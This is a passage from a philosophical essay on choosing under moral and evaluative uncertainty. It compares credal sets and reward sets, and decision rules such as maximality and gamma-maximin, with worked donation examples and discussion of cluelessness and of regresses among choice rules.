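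A second case also concerns unweighted sets of views. John is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may do whatever either view permits, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. MacAskill and colleagues find this result bizarre. Like Elga's two bets, the case suggests that acts permitted separately can form a sequence that no single view would endorse.

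### When there may be no fact

The claim that moral and factual uncertainty need the same treatment assumes that there are moral facts to be uncertain about. Someone torn between human welfare and the survival of other species may not know which matters more, or there may be no fact about which matters more.

If evidence can reveal the relevant fact, a single prior and a moderately wide credal set will usually come to agree, and the single prior is easier to use. A credal set describes the agent's position better when there is a fact that no evidence can reveal. In that case a single prior stays stable whether it reflects knowledge or ignorance, but the width of the set still shows how uncertain the agent is. The set does not make the agent's beliefs more accurate, however, and the agent could reasonably act on a single prior and report how the choice would change under other priors.

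If there is no fact of the matter, there is nothing for a credence in A to be about, and a reward set is more suitable. It also fits non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues argue that non-cognitivists have trouble explaining moral uncertainty, because it involves both the importance of a reason and the person's certainty about it. Someone can be nearly certain that they have a weak reason to satisfy a whim, and doubtful that they have a strong reason to save a stranger's two children at the cost of their own child's life. A desire has only its strength, which cannot represent both quantities, but a reward set needs to represent only importance.

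Someone may have settled exactly how much they care about people and other species, even if no fact determines how much they should care. A single reward function then represents their values. A set of reward functions suits those whose values are still in conflict, such as the agents in Levi's account.

People can also be unsure whether there is a fact about which evaluation is correct. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.28 that A is correct, 0.30 that B is correct, and 0.42 that neither is correct because A, B and every weighted mixture of them are equally acceptable. The total weight on A then ranges from 0.28 to 0.70, depending on which acceptable evaluation the agent uses for the last possibility. The running example has the same range, but here it comes from exact credences, one of which is in an indeterminate view.

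In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross object that the dominant theories of choice under evaluative uncertainty cannot handle credence in indeterminate theories. They also think the dominant theories demand too much and leave no room for supererogation (doing more good than morality requires). On their view, an option is rationally permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some rationally permissible preferences, and likewise for moral permissibility and morally permissible preferences.

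If every weight on A from 0.28 to 0.70 corresponds to permissible preferences, options 1, 2 and 3 are permissible on this view, the same three that E-admissibility allows. Here, though, the agent may choose any of them because several preferences are acceptable, whether or not the evidence is unspecific. The view avoids the dispute about whether thin evidence requires imprecise credences, but it needs an account of which preferences are permissible.

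For theories that leave some comparisons open, MacAskill and colleagues suggest completing each theory by assigning numbers that respect all the comparisons it does make. One option is then more appropriate than another if it has higher expected choiceworthiness under every completion. For the agent with credences of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42, this rules out only options 4 and 6. Option 5 remains because no single option beats it under every completion. The two proposals differ in the same way as E-admissibility and maximality, even though the agent's credences are exact.

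### Paralysis

A set that reflects all of an agent's doubts may be so wide that it rules out hardly anything. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, raises this problem for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. An action's indirect effects are very hard to foresee and may matter far more than its direct effects. If maximality is the right rule under uncertainty this deep, it may not support the movement's usual advice about which causes to prioritise. Mogensen concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that supports this advice, gives due weight to the long-term future, and does not understate how uncertain we are.

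For example, suppose a donation for malaria nets has a direct value of 10, and a donation to a theatre has a value of 1. The nets could also have long-term effects worth 1,000 or −1,000. If p is the credence that these effects are good, the nets exceed the theatre in expected value by 2,000p − 991. If p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the difference ranges from −191 to 209, so maximality permits either donation.

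The answer from a single prior depends on whether p is above or below 0.4955, so an agent with no grounds for the third decimal place of a credence has little reason to trust that answer. Minimax regret selects the nets, since their largest regret is 191 and the theatre's is 209. But gamma-maximin selects the theatre, because the expected value of the nets could be as low as −190. The example therefore supports only the claim that such choices stay open if the decision rule is permissive.

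One commenter on the forum post *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that similar reasoning would apply to self-interest, yet nobody concludes that they may as well wander blindly into traffic. The example shows that inscrutable effects do not always prevent a definite choice, but it may not answer Mogensen. A person's own interests end with their life, so a serious accident is likely to outweigh most of the indirect effects on them. An impartial agent, however, has to count effects on everyone, with no similar limit in time.

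The same discussion includes the complaint that arguments about cluelessness merely restate that the world is complex and that people should think before acting. Lewis (2023) is more constructive. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, he mostly rejects imprecise credences and treats cluelessness as having fragile credences, which further inquiry could easily change. He thinks questions about our influence on the distant future are extremely hard but not totally intractable, and he criticises people who guess naively about them while carefully investigating less important matters.

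This advice is sensible when inquiry can help. In the donation example, learning enough to move p well above or below 0.4955 would settle the choice. But if no evidence bears on whether A or B is correct, the credence in A relative to B is not fragile, and more research into an action's effects cannot resolve the doubt about their value. With a reward set containing only A and B, all six options in the running example are maximal even though the agent knows exactly what each one leads to.

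An agent could also decide on other grounds when expected value does not settle the choice. In the donation example, this might mean comparing only the direct benefits and choosing the nets. But it is hard to justify ignoring effects that could be 100 times as large. This reply is more convincing for values, since someone who finds A and B equally acceptable can choose between them out of loyalty or habit without denying anything they believe.

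Even a small credence in an indeterminate theory can seem to cause paralysis. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an agent who is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism and gives 0.01% credence to a view on which nobody's wellbeing is comparable with anyone else's. The agent can save a hundred lives, worth 1,000,000 according to utilitarianism, or prevent a different person's headache, worth 1. On one completion of the other view, saving the lives is worth 1 and preventing the headache is worth a trillion. Preventing the headache then has an expected value of about 100 million, against about 1 million for saving the lives. On other completions, saving the lives has the higher expected value.

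To fix this, they rescale each completion so that the options' values have the same variance as they do under utilitarianism. The lives are then worth about 1 million in expectation and the headache about 101, even under the completion that most favours the headache. This restores the obvious verdict, but their calculation takes the variance over only the options in the example, so adding an option can change the scale, as it can in Lockhart's proposal.

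"Paralysis" is a slightly misleading name for the problem, because an agent with several permissible options can still act by taking any of them. The drawback is that the theory no longer implies that someone who funded the theatre made a mistake. This is acceptable if neither donation really is better, but disappointing if one is much better and the agent cannot find out which.

### Doubt about the choice rule

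An agent who adopts a credal set needs a rule for choosing with it, and may be unsure which rule is right. *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless* (van Capelleveen, 2022) examines the idea that agents should also take this uncertainty into account. Suppose an agent has equal credence in four rules and wants the option most likely to be permissible in the running example.

| Rule | Permissible options |
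|---|---|
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Gamma-maximin | 5 |
| Minimax regret | 5 |

Option 5 is permissible under three of the four rules, and option 3 under two. But E-admissibility has three versions. The agent could use it alone, apply Levi's security test to the E-admissible options, or choose the E-admissible option that is best over the widest range of credences. Option 3 is permissible under all three versions, so if each counts as a separate rule, option 3 is permissible under four of six rules and option 5 under three. Giving each choice rule equal weight is therefore no more reliable than giving each moral theory equal weight, because the result depends on how the rules are counted.

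Van Capelleveen argues that there is no plausible candidate for a single correct second-order rule, meaning a rule for deciding what to do when unsure about the first-order rules. The second-order rules that can handle imprecise credences are variations on the first-order ones. It would be strange for agents to consider their doubt about maximality, for example, but ignore the same doubt about its second-order version.

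The alternative is to add a third-order rule for doubt about the second-order rules, and so on without end. Van Capelleveen describes a case in which the rules disagree at every level, so nothing settles whether any option is permissible. Yet the agent has credence only in rules that always permit at least one option. The agent can therefore be certain that some option is permissible, but the hierarchy implies otherwise.

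MacAskill and colleagues worry less about such regresses. Someone who can doubt a rule at any given level may not be able to doubt the rules at all levels at once, and people can barely understand a question four levels up. Sepielli adds that the rules may converge in what they recommend, even if the agent remains unsure which is correct. They may also rule out some of the same options. All four rules in the table exclude options 4 and 6, so an agent who has narrowed the choice to these rules can reject both options without choosing a rule.

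Van Capelleveen concludes that agents should instead follow whichever rule for imprecise credences is correct, even if they cannot tell which that is. This stops the regress but gives agents little help, and he accepts that effective altruists will often be unavoidably clueless about what to do. He also criticises Mogensen for implicitly relying on My Favourite Theory when working out the practical consequences of cluelessness.

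Someone with a single prior can also doubt their choice rule, for example because they are unsure how much to avoid risk. Sepielli thinks nobody who wants rules to guide action has a principled place to stop. But most people who use a single prior agree on maximising expected value, whereas defenders of sets disagree about the basic rule, so the problem arises much sooner for them.
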